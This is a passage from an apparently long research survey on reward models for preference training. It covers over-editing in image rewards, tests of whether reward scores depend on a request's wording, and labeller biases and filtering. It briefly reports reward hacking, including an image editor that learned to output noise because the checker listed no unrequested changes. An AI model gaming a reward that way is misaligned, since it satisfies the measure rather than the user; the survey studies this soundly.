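Training with HPSv2 made the pictures from both generators, FLUX.1 Fill and BrushNet, brighter. This brought FLUX.1 Fill's pictures closer to those GPT-4 rated highly, but made BrushNet's too bright. With more training data, BrushNet's scores from reward models kept improving while its GPT-4 ratings fell. GPT-4's ratings are a substitute for human ones, although in a separate blind comparison people also tended to prefer the generators that Shen and colleagues had trained on the combined rankings of several reward models.

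A follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), traced the opposing preferences to differences in the reward models' training data. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the data, as with length in text. PickScore's preference for muted pictures could also explain why its scores didn't keep rising with guidance scale.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that each reward model brought its own biases to training, but that all of them failed to penalise distorted structures in the pictures.

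### Edits that change too much

Image editing is the closest visual equivalent of asking for "a bit friendlier", because the user supplies a starting point and asks for a change. For *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for this task on over 200,000 comparisons. Trained annotators gave each edit two scores from 1 to 4, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality. The guidelines required them to mark an edit down if it changed anything the user hadn't asked to change.

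Wu and colleagues report that EditReward still made two kinds of error. It sometimes gave high scores to edits that were too bright or too saturated. In one example, it gave about 3.8 out of 4 to a picture that human experts rated about 2.0 because the colours were excessive and implausible. It also sometimes gave high scores to edits that needlessly altered the background, including about 3.5 for one that badly distorted it. Wu and colleagues don't report how often either error occurred.

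In the first example, the score clearly favoured brighter colours than people liked. But unless the instruction asked for brighter colours, this is a fixed bias and not an exaggerated reading of the request. Wu and colleagues suspect that it came from the vision-language model on which they built EditReward. The second error is over-editing, which means changing things the request didn't mention. If someone asks for a red car to be made blue and the street behind it changes too, the edit has gone beyond the request without making the car too blue.

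#### Rewards for changing as little as possible

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, argue that human preference data does little to train reward models to penalise over-editing. People who glance at an attractive edit may not notice that the background has changed, so their choice between edits mostly reflects other qualities. EditReward suggests that the problem can remain even when annotators are told to look for such changes.

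Their alternative, ARRO, replaces the single preference score with two counts. A vision-language model compares the original picture with several edited versions and lists the requested changes that are missing and the changes that nobody requested. A language model merges the lists for all the versions into a shared checklist, and the first model then checks each version against it. The two rewards are

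r₁ = −(number of requested changes that are missing)

r₂ = −(number of changes that nobody requested)

The researchers trained the editor FLUX.1 Kontext with different combinations of these rewards. They measured the results with EditScore, a learned model that scores edits out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Average EditScore |
|---|---|
| No further training | 5.21 |
| r₁ only | 4.09 |
| r₂ only | About 0 |
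| Both, combined before scaling | 4.35 |
| Both, scaled separately | 5.88 |

When trained on r₁ alone, the editor changed too much, because nothing discouraged it from altering the rest of the picture. When trained on r₂ alone, it learned to produce noise, for which the checker listed no unrequested changes. Combining the rewards helped only when the researchers first put them on a common scale, because otherwise the one that varied more outweighed the other.

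On 600 test pictures, the average change outside the object the user wanted to edit fell by 8.4% with ARRO and by 6.8% with training on EditScore's own ratings for following the prompt and for consistency, so learned scores don't always encourage over-editing. But training on EditScore's ratings made the edits worse in other ways, and the average EditScore fell to 3.78. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of edits from the two trained versions, ten people preferred ARRO's in 61% of judgments and the other version's in 23%.

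Other researchers have worked on rewards that protect the parts of an image that an edit should leave unchanged. *CoCoEdit* (2026) notes that reward models which judge a whole image often miss small changes, so it adds a reward for keeping the pixels outside the edited region similar. If applied strictly, this reward could penalise changes the edit requires, such as the light a new lamp casts on a wall. *PreserveReward* (2026) instead trains a reward model to use the instruction and the rest of the scene to tell necessary changes from unintended ones.

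These rewards are mainly designed to catch changes in the wrong place, so they may miss an edit that goes too far in the right place. ARRO's training instructions cover six kinds of edit, such as adding, removing or moving an object, and its rewards count changes without measuring their size. If someone asks for a slightly darker sky and gets a black one, the checker might list the extra darkness as an unrequested change, or it might count the request as done. The measure of change outside the edited region would miss the error because all the excess is in the sky.

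## Whether the wording of a request changes the score

A reward model can favour an exaggerated reading of a request only if its scores depend on the request. If a warm email got the same score whether the user had asked for a friendlier version or a cooler one, the error would be a fixed bias unrelated to the request. Training doesn't guarantee that the scores depend on the request. A reward model receives the request and the reply as one piece of text, and it can predict many choices just by learning which replies people tend to like.

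### Hiding the conversation from a reward model

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, studied how much one reward model uses the context, meaning everything in a conversation before the reply. They built the model from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of conversations in which people chose between two replies.

Dou and colleagues first examined attention, the weights inside a language model that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a later one. They looked at the weights for the marker at the end of the reply, because the score comes from that marker. Averaged over the layers they show, about 15% of the weight went to the context, 10% to the reply and 75% to the markers that open and close each part. They conclude that the context gets too little attention, but these weights are poor evidence that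 the reward model neglects the request. The reply got even less weight, and language models often put heavy weight on such markers although the markers carry little meaning.

Deleting the context is a more direct test. Dou and colleagues removed increasing amounts of the context, starting from the beginning of the conversation, and measured how often the reward model still picked the reply people had chosen.

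| Share of the context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The user's latest message comes at the end of the conversation, so it is removed last. In a conversation of 300 tokens (words or parts of words), the final 10% is 30 tokens, enough for a short question. The small drop in accuracy when 90% is removed may therefore show only that the reward model doesn't need the earlier conversation. Accuracy falls faster once part of the latest message is removed, so the reward model does use that message.

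The figure for 97% is more worrying, because the reward model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing with almost no context. Some of this is legitimate, since a rude or muddled reply is bad whatever the user asked, and a reply often reveals the question. But if a reward model can do this well from the reply alone, training does little to teach it how the right reply changes with the request.

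Dou and colleagues also edited conversations so that a good reply no longer fitted. In one, they changed the user's last question from tips on switching to a plant-based diet to tips on reducing environmental impact. The same reply, about planning meals and trying recipes, scored 3.06 before the change and 2.91 after it. The small drop is weak evidence of a flaw in the reward model, because comparing scores across different requests means little.

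A test on a dataset called RPR avoids this problem by comparing the same two replies under two scenarios, with reply A better in one and reply B better in the other. The reward model usually scored the same reply higher in both scenarios. It switched correctly for only 19% of the pairs, fewer than the 25% expected from random choices, so confusion about the scenarios alone doesn't explain the result. This is consistent with a fixed preference, although the result comes from a single reward model whose training data didn't include scenarios of this kind.

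To make the reward model use the context more, Dou and colleagues had a language model mark the relevant parts of each conversation, then changed the training loss to favour attention to those parts. Average accuracy on preference data from other sources rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%. The benefit was larger when they used the scores to train chatbots. On summarisation, where a good reply must match the text above it, GPT-4o preferred the summary from the chatbot trained on the new scores 62% of the time and the standard chatbot's 29%.

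### Guessing the request from the reply

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to reward the part of a reply that depends on the request. If a reply does what the user asked, one should be able to infer the request from the reply. Politeness or padding that would fit any request doesn't help with that inference.

They collected 20,000 requests with four replies each, written by different sources. A language model turned each request into a list of numbers, x, and each reply into a list of features, u. They then trained a decoder, a simple linear formula that predicts x from u, and measured its error:

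s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

The decoder learns L and b, and a low s means the request is easy to recover from the reply. The four replies to a request differ in style but share whatever the request called for, so the decoder learns to rely on the shared part.

As a check, GPT-4o-mini rewrote good replies in a different style while keeping their facts. The decoder had a lower error on the original than on the rewrite up to 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than guessing at telling the replies people chose from the ones they rejected. Both replies were usually about the right thing, so people must have chosen between them for other reasons.

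Lu and colleagues then added k(s_chosen − s_rejected) to the difference in scores inside the Bradley-Terry formula, where k sets the strength of the correction. To fit the same choices as before, the reward model has to learn its usual score minus k·s, which favours replies that reveal the request. The accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

For requests about style, this correction could backfire. Anyone who read the email that begins "Dearest Sam!!" would guess that the user had asked for something friendly, whereas the version at warmth 5 could be an ordinary work email. If the decoder's error follows the same pattern, it is lower for the gushing version, and the correction encourages the exaggeration that the user didn't want. This is a conjecture, since the rewrites that Lu and colleagues describe make replies longer or slightly off topic,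 and neither change exaggerates the quality that the user had asked for.

Their mathematical argument also assumes that style is independent of the request. That is reasonable for a maths question, but a request for a friendlier email is mostly about style.

### Four replies, each right for one request

The best way to test whether a reward model adapts to requests is to keep the replies the same and change the request so that a different reply is right. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, did this with 1,097 sets of four replies. Language models wrote the replies to differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. Each of these had five levels. For length, they were terse, concise, moderate, detailed and verbose.

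A language model then read all four replies and wrote a request for each, so that each reply was the best choice for its own request. In one set, the replies explain what armed robbery is. A short, highly formal reply goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every request and tested 24 models.

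A model that ignored the request would rank the four replies in the same order every time. Each pair of replies appears twice, once with each reply as the right answer, so this model would be right in half the comparisons. Its top-ranked reply would be right for one request in four. The table compares these figures with the results for some of the reward models.

| Reward model | Picks the right reply from a pair | Picks the right reply from all four |
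|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that ignores the request | 50% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |

All of these reward models clearly use the request. A little algebra shows by how much. Let f be the share of pairs for which a model changes its choice correctly when the request changes, and g the share for which it changes the wrong way round. For the rest it keeps the same favourite and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

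f + (1 − f − g)/2 = 1/2 + (f − g)/2

An accuracy of 70% means that f − g is 40%, so the best reward model must have adapted correctly on at least 40% of pairs and may have stuck with one favourite on as many as 60%.

That is a much better result than the 19% that Dou and colleagues found, but the two tests used different reward models and different data. Zhou and Li's requests also gave more clues than real users do, because a language model had written each one with the right reply in view. The researchers inspected a fifth of the sets by hand but collected no human judgments of which reply a person making the request would want.

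The scores also change when a request is paraphrased, even if its meaning stays the same. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four replies in the same order for all three versions of a request only 58% of the time. Some of the changes in order were probably swaps between replies with nearly equal scores. Still, measuring overshoot with a single vague request is unreliable, because a different reply might have scored highest if the user had written "a little warmer" instead of "a bit friendlier".

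### Telling the model what the user likes

Another way to change the right answer is to describe the user. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two Skywork reward models and four LLM judges profiles of imaginary people, then had them choose between two replies. Each profile included values based on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and style preferences for length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

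Without a profile of the user, the models' choices showed their default preferences. They generally favoured replies that were long, hard to read and cold, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. The preference for cold replies is only weak evidence against a general preference for gushing, because the test included nothing as curt as "March figures by Friday." On an automatic measure of sentiment that runs from −1 to 1, the cold replies averaged 0.70 and the warm ones 0.97.

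The best model's accuracy rose from 42% to about 75% when Ghate and colleagues gave it a full profile of around 200 statements about values, most of them irrelevant to the question. Accuracy exceeded 99% when they supplied only the relevant preferences, but they had kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under that condition, which guaranteed a near-perfect score. The 75% result still shows that models often fail to use a stated preference when it is surrounded by other information.

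The models followed preferences about style more readily than preferences about values. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the reply with the matching style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. For the Qwen-based Skywork reward model, the gap was 47 points. A stated wish for warmth can therefore strongly affect a reward model's choice. These results don't show whether the effect is too strong, because each style had only two levels. For a user who liked warmth, the models chose between a warm reply and a cold one, and were never offered a reply that was much too warm.

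### Asking for the worst thing instead of the best

The clearest evidence that scores follow the wording comes from one-word answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Llama have about 128,000 tokens each, and those based on Google's Gemma have about 256,000. The team repeated this for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is.

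Positive words scored higher for "greatest" and "best", but negative words scored higher on average for "worst". A reward model with only a fixed bias towards positive words would have scored them higher in all three cases.

On average, the scores also rose more steeply with a word's strength when the word was of the kind the question asked for. For "best", the scores differed more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones in nine of the ten reward models. For "worst", the average pattern reversed, but the negative words had the steeper slope in only five models.

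A few answers, such as "depends", "impossible" and the invented word "sonder", scored well whether the question asked for the "best" or the "worst". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones for every question. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for positive words being more common, this preference for common words remained in two of the ten reward models for "best" and eight for "worst". In a search for longer answers with one small reward model, the word "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in the rejected replies of safety training data.

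Two reward models sometimes scored a word higher in capitals, a possible sign of exaggeration, but neither always did. A Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest score, 4.59, to "LOVE", compared with 4.34 for "love". A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28, a gap that implies a 72% chance that people would prefer the capitals. But the first model scored "wonder" slightly above "WONDER", and the second gave its highest score to "freedom" in lowercase. The questions are also a poor test of exaggeration, because someone who asks for the greatest thing ever wants an extreme answer, and it is hard to go too far.

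### A word that loses its lower limit

"Creative" is vaguer than "greatest". A creative story should be unusual but still be a story. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether small language models apply both requirements when they act as judges. They tested two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on people's or models' choices between answers. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning.

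Each judge compared 60 short stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the real story.

| Stage of training | OLMo-2, asked for "more creative" | Zephyr, asked for "more creative" | OLMo-2, asked for "better" | Zephyr, asked for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95% | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| SFT | 47% | 13% | 97% | 88% |
| DPO | 47% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
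| Reinforcement learning | 48% | No such stage | 98% | No such stage |

One word in the question accounted for the difference. Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested the two SFT judges with the standard chat format, and the results hardly changed.

The judges failed in different ways. The trained OLMo-2 judges scored near 50% because they mostly answered "A" whichever story was in that position, so their results are not evidence about exaggeration. Zephyr's SFT judge confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text was any good. If they are right, this is the best example so far of a vague word leading to an extreme reading, because scrambled text is about as unusual as text can be.

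But this result doesn't fit the theory about comparison training. The error appeared after SFT, before the judge had learned from any preference data, and after DPO the judge chose 60% of the scrambled texts, down from 87%. These judges are also LLMs that answer in words, so a reward model trained to give scores might behave differently.

On pairs of ordinary stories, the choices were less bizarre. Zephyr's DPO judge somewhat favoured the less predictable story when asked about creativity, but each pair came from two different stages of training, so the judge may have been favouring the later model's stories rather than surprise. When the judges compared a story written for the given prompt with one written for a different prompt, they chose the right one only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which was "better". A judge that can barely tell which story fits the prompt is unlikely to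 be sensitive to the difference between "a bit sad" and "very sad".

### Padding an answer to "What is huli?"

Vague questions can also draw replies with too much information. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss the question "What is huli?", which doesn't specify a language or subject. They studied rubrics, checklists that one language model writes for a request and another uses to grade the replies. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and is marked yes or no. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

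One reply explained that "huli" means "to turn" in Hawaiian, described the grilled dish huli huli, and mentioned possible meanings in other Pacific languages. The other listed several uses of the Hawaiian word, but it also included weakly supported ones, such as playful trickery, and a stray reference to a different dish. A rubric written from a single point of view gave both replies the same score. Fu and colleagues' method, which combines criteria from five roles, such as a user, a teacher and a subject expert, ranked the first reply higher.

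They blame the criteria that the single rubric left out, such as expressing the right degree of uncertainty, but that can't be the whole explanation. The single rubric already included criteria for accurate and verifiable information, with a weight of 3, and for avoiding irrelevant material, with a weight of 2. The weights add up to 13, so the padded reply would have lost 5/13 of the available score if it had failed both. The grading model evidently didn't mark it down for them.

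A yes-or-no checklist doesn't reward excess as a score that keeps rising does, but it may not penalise it either. If a criterion is whether the reply gives an example, a second or tenth example leaves the score unchanged unless another criterion penalises padding. Likewise, if the only criterion for the email were "Is it friendlier than the draft?", the versions at 4, 5 and 9 would all pass.

Rubrics can also build in an extreme reading. In another example from Fu and colleagues, a user asks for an analysis of the strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The single rubric gave its highest weight to listing all of them, while the combined one rewarded admitting that this was impractical and proposing a narrower scope. The first rubric matched the literal request, but few people would want to read the result.

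### An exaggerating reward model would pass

High accuracy on a test like RMGAP isn't evidence that a reward model reads requests correctly, as the email example from the start shows. The draft has a warmth of 3, and the user wants a 5 after asking for "a bit friendlier" and a 2 after asking for "a bit less friendly". Suppose a test offers only those two emails, and the reward model picks whichever is closer to its peak.

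| What the reward model does | Peak and choice when the user wants 5 | Peak and choice when the user wants 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both requests correctly | Peak 5, picks 5 | Peak 2, picks 2 | 100% |
| Over-reads: triples the step | Peak 9, picks 5 | Peak 0, picks 2 | 100% |
| Has a fixed taste: adds 4 | Peak 9, picks 5 | Peak 6, picks 5 | 50% |
| Does both: doubles the step, then adds 2 | Peak 9, picks 5 | Peak 3, picks 2 | 100% |

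The reward model that triples every step is as accurate as the one that makes no errors. Accuracy falls only when a fixed taste is strong enough to outweigh the request. The best reward model in RMGAP got 30% of pairs wrong, and these errors more naturally suggest fixed tastes, or a weak grasp of the request, than over-reading. There could still be any amount of over-reading in the 70% it got right.

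The reward models in these studies seem to have default preferences that the request shifts, sometimes by too little to change which reply scores highest. Fixed preferences alone can't explain accuracy well above 50% in RMGAP, the higher scores for negative words when the question is about the worst thing, or why the reward model in an earlier section favoured lists much more in how-to guides than elsewhere. But some preferences clearly persist whatever the request, as in the four image reward models that favoured attractive faces under every caption.

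A reward model over-reads a request when its scores shift too much in response to the wording, and none of the tests on reward models here could have detected that. A reward model that hardly responds to "a bit friendlier" can't exaggerate it, but the scope for exaggeration may be growing. Between Skywork's two Llama-based reward models, the net share of pairs on which the choice changed correctly with the request, f − g, rose from 29% to 36%.

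## Whether the people who label the data prefer too much

If labelers keep choosing gushing emails, a reward model that scores those emails highly has learned its training data correctly, and the exaggeration comes from the labelers. They may choose gushing emails because they like warmer emails than most users do, because they misjudge what the requester wanted, or because they have no real opinion and pick whichever email stands out.

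### Judging replies to someone else's request

In single-turn labelling, the standard way to collect preference data, a labeller reads a conversation up to the user's latest message, compares possible replies and picks the best one, and the task ends there. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recent example. Their team at Nvidia took requests from logs of other people's chats, and more than 6,400 hired labellers compared replies from 17 language models. A labeller who came across a request for a "friendly reminder" couldn't ask the user how friendly the reminder should be, and never found out whether the chosen reply helped.

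Zhang and colleagues (2024) speculated that this leads labellers to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" over clarifying questions. They proposed double-turn labelling, in which the labeller answers each clarifying question, sees the chatbot's next reply, and only then chooses between the questions and the direct answers. A question that leads to the right result can therefore beat a confident guess. A direct answer wins any tie, so that the chatbot doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

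The researchers tested the idea with simulated users. They took short factual questions for which several people had supplied answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A language model played the users and replied to the chatbot's clarifying questions. The researchers then ranked the clarifying questions by how many users ended up with the answer they wanted, and trained three chatbots on the rankings. For comparison, they trained the same chatbots on rankings from a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a system finds most of the wanted answers and gives few others.

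| Chatbot | Before preference training | Trained on single-turn rankings | Trained on double-turn rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labelling outperformed single-turn labelling by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But every candidate in this comparison was a clarifying question, so the experiment shows only that the single-turn reward model was poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't show that the model preferred presumptuous answers to clarifying questions.

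Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots that could either ask a question or answer, using only double-turn rankings. They asked 56% to 61% of the time. The one based on Llama 2 was hardly better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions, scoring 53.7% against 52.1% for random guesses made at the same rate.

Preferring complete answers is also different from preferring extreme ones. If a chatbot responds to "make this email a bit friendlier" by asking "How well do you know Sam?", a labeler who judges only that one reply may well prefer a finished email. But that doesn't explain why the labeler would choose the version at warmth 9 over the version at 5, since both are finished.

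### Long answers to vague requests

Vague requests are common, and chatbots often answer them at length. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of chats. By this classification, more than 23% left out something important. For example, "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car" doesn't name the city.

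A chatbot can respond to a vague request by refusing, answering directly, covering several possibilities, asking up to three questions, or asking a long list of them. Herlihy and colleagues use "conversational prior" to mean how often a chatbot does each by default. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, however vague the request. In their tests with made-up requests for recommendations, its direct answers to the vaguest requests were longer than any other kind of response, because it added explanations and extra suggestions. Asking a few questions first took fewer words and led to film recommendations that better fitted the simulated user's wishes.

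Like Zhang and colleagues, Herlihy and colleagues suspect that single-turn labelling is the cause, but they didn't test this. Two other possible causes they give are that labellers may give the feedback they think the developer expects, and that a long answer doesn't burden labellers as it does the user. To support the second, they cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that labellers tend to prefer longer replies than users do.

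That finding is the most direct evidence here that labelers want more than users do. But the people who judged the edited replies described in an earlier section slightly preferred less of the qualities tested, on average (a correlation of −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the reward models). Most of them were also hired, and they hadn't written the questions either, so judging someone else's request doesn't always make people favour more.

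Herlihy and colleagues' formal argument helps explain why. Single-turn training in effect looks for the reply that best fits, on average, the wishes labelers attribute to users, whereas a good chatbot needs the reply that best fits the wishes users really have. Under the earlier formula for satisfaction, the best single email matches the average wish. If users want a warmth of 5 on average, the reward model's peak is one step too warm when labelers guess 6 and one step too cold when they guess 4. Not knowing what the user meant makes errors more likely, but something else has to push the guesses upwards.

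Labelers may look for signs that a reply did what the request asked. Someone who reads "friendlier" and then sees a version with one added "Thanks!" might wonder whether the chatbot had done anything. The person sending the email would think about how Sam will react. This is a conjecture, and none of these studies compared labelers' guesses about intensity with the requesters' own wishes.

### When a choice isn't a preference

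In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to question whether labelers' choices always express preferences. Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Other research found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher.

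A labeler who has never thought about how warm a reminder should be could do the same. If they notice the exclamation marks first, they may choose based on those. Ghafouri and colleagues would test for this by showing the labeler the same pair of emails again later, rewording the instructions, or swapping the order of the emails. A labeler with a real preference should choose the same email each time.

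They also describe a problem that these checks can't detect. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The second labeler would consistently and sincerely prefer the warmer email, but that preference wouldn't answer the question the developer meant to ask, and it might have nothing to do with what the requester wanted.

Random choices by labelers mostly add noise. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that they shrink the gaps between scores without changing which reply scores highest. But Ghafouri and colleagues found errors that weren't random. In two datasets, removing the least consistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings concern harm and values, where opinions may be less settled than on the tone of an email.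 The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is plainly better.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for doubtful labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations. A reward model trained on them still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge which reply was more helpful and harmless. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times.

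When two separately trained models reject the same label, the labeler may have made a mistake, or the models may share a bias. One can't tell which without asking the person who wrote the request.

One of their results suggests that training on human choices can reduce how much a reward model favours eloquence. Before training on HH-RLHF, the model scored eloquent replies 1.40 points higher than others, after adjusting for 18 other features such as helpfulness. After training, the difference was 0.81. The model had learned its earlier bias from other preference data, so whether labellers strengthen or weaken that bias seems to depend on the dataset. Anthropic's labellers were choosing for helpfulness and harmlessness, so eloquence may have influenced their choices less.

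### Keeping only the clear choices

Developers often discard comparisons on which labelers disagree or have only a weak preference. One reason is that a yes-or-no label doesn't show how close the choice was. If p is the share of people who prefer the better reply in a pair, Lin and colleagues calculate that the resulting error in the training loss is proportional to

Var(p) + (1 − average p)²

This measure is zero if everyone agrees on every pair, and it grows as choices get closer or more varied. Lin and colleagues therefore train a first reward model on all the data, use it to score each pair, drop the pairs with the smallest score differences, and train again. In their experiments, this produced better reward models and chatbots, even though it left less data.

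The same method could remove the evidence of where people's ideal point lies. This is an inference from the ideal point formula, as Lin and colleagues' theory doesn't address the question. Suppose users want a warmth of 4, k is 0.2 as before, and the training emails have warmth levels from 1 to 5. Of the ten possible pairs, only the four that include the email at 1 differ in satisfaction by at least 0.5. If a developer kept only those four, the warmer email would usually win each comparison. The discarded pairs would include 4 against 5, the only pair in which people tend to prefer the cooler email.

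Some of the peak would remain. The email at 4 beats the one at 1 about 71% of the time, and the email at 5 beats it about 69% of the time, so a reward model with enough data could still score the email at 4 higher than the one at 5. But that gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 3,800 comparisons of each pair. Comparing the emails at 4 and 5 directly would take about 1,600 comparisons to reach the same threshold.

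With a wider range of replies, a strict filter can discourage excess instead. If the replies cover every level of warmth from 0 to 10, only five pairs get at least 95% agreement. Each compares the email at 10 with one between 2 and 6, and people prefer the cooler one. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn clearly that the email at 10 is too warm. Keeping only the clear choices therefore makes it harder to tell exactly which level people like best, but it encourages excess only if the replies were mostly too mild to begin with.

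#### Filters for agreement

Some developers select pairs by how much labelers agree. HPSv3's developers, for example, required more than 95% confidence in that agreement when building their image reward model. A simple filter of this kind keeps a pair only if three labelers all choose the same reply. Suppose the labelers share the same tastes and choose independently. If 71% of people prefer one reply, all three labelers agree about 38% of the time, and 94% of those agreements are on that reply. If people are almost evenly split, the three labelers agree only about 25% of the time.

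This filter triples every gap in score, because the odds of a unanimous choice are the cube of the odds of a single labeler's choice. Tripling every gap doesn't move the peak, but the filter leaves fewer close comparisons near it, and a rule that required five labelers to agree would leave far fewer.

The filter used for HelpSteer3 also affects vague requests. Three to five people labeled each pair of replies on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, since this suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that someone had missed something. They also excluded from reward-model training any pair whose labels averaged to a tie.

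Suppose some labelers think a request for a "friendly" email calls for a friendliness of 4 and others think it calls for a 9. They would strongly disagree about which email was better, so the filter might well drop the pair. It would tend to keep requests that everyone reads the same way. A reward model trained on the remaining data would have fewer examples of the requests that are hardest to interpret, and would have to extrapolate from clearer ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement in their finished data partly to this filtering, so the agreement figure doesn't show that labelers found vague requests easy.

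### What labelers are told about excess

The instructions for HelpSteer3 discourage unrequested additions. To earn the top helpfulness rating, a reply must be "to the point without any unnecessary information". When two replies seem equally good, labelers should slightly prefer the shorter one.

The guide comes close to describing an ideal point for two qualities, length and complexity of language. A reply loses marks for clarity if irrelevant details make it too long, and for completeness if it is too short because something important is missing. Labelers should also mark a reply down if its language is much more complex or much simpler than the request called for.

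But the guide has loopholes. It tells labelers to generally prefer answers made clearer by "relevant additional explanations" or by formatting such as lists and tables. A labeler who likes thorough replies could count almost any extra paragraph as a relevant explanation. The guide also has no scale for warmth, drama or flattery, so someone comparing the emails at 5 and 9 would have to decide whether the extra praise counted as irrelevant content, an awkward style or a better response to the word "friendly".

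The guide addresses part of Zhang and colleagues' complaint about single-turn labelling. Under the guide, labellers may assume that the conversation will continue and may choose a clarifying question as the best reply. They should generally prefer a reply that addresses an ambiguity in the request, but they shouldn't penalise one that ignores the ambiguity if it follows a natural interpretation. However, they still judge a clarifying question without seeing what it leads to.

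It is hard to tell how closely labelers follow the instructions. They had to explain each choice in a sentence or two, and 31% of the explanations used a word connected with length or detail. The words counted include both "concise" and "thorough", so the figure doesn't show whether labelers preferred short or detailed replies. Lambert warns that many biases come from habits that the written criteria don't cover. For example, the beginning of a reply can influence a labeler too much, and people may favour a reply that flatters or agrees with the user. Lambert considers a preference for length or formatting easier to detect and correct than one for flattery. Even a clear criterion may not prevent bias. For example, people asked to judge the quality of photographs ranked attractive faces higher.

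### Readers who say they like plain writing

If ordinary readers enjoy excess, they should praise rich and elaborate writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 131 college-educated readers, recruited online, and 28 trained writers to choose between short passages that imitated well-known authors and to explain their choices. In each pair, a trained writer wrote one passage and a language model wrote the other, and the judges didn't know which was which.

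The ordinary readers mostly gave reasons that favoured plain writing. They liked passages that flowed well, were easy to follow or got to the point. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences, were "so unbearably long". Several also called passages moving or beautiful, but the trained writers paid much more attention to imagery, voice and rhythm.

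Their choices fit these reasons less well. When the language models worked from instructions and sample passages, the trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and ordinary readers in 44.0%. With 150 pairs, 44% isn't clearly different from an even split. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the trained writers recognised the models' clichés and overly ornamental language. If so, ordinary readers neither sought out the ornament nor penalised it much.

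If labelers are indifferent to exaggeration, that could affect a reward model as much as a preference for it would. When they choose an overwritten passage about half the time, their choices don't train the model to score it lower. A small bias from another source, or a gap in the training data, could then determine which passage scores highest.

The ordinary readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the trained writers' judgments of quality. A majority vote among five such readers is unreliable for any single pair.

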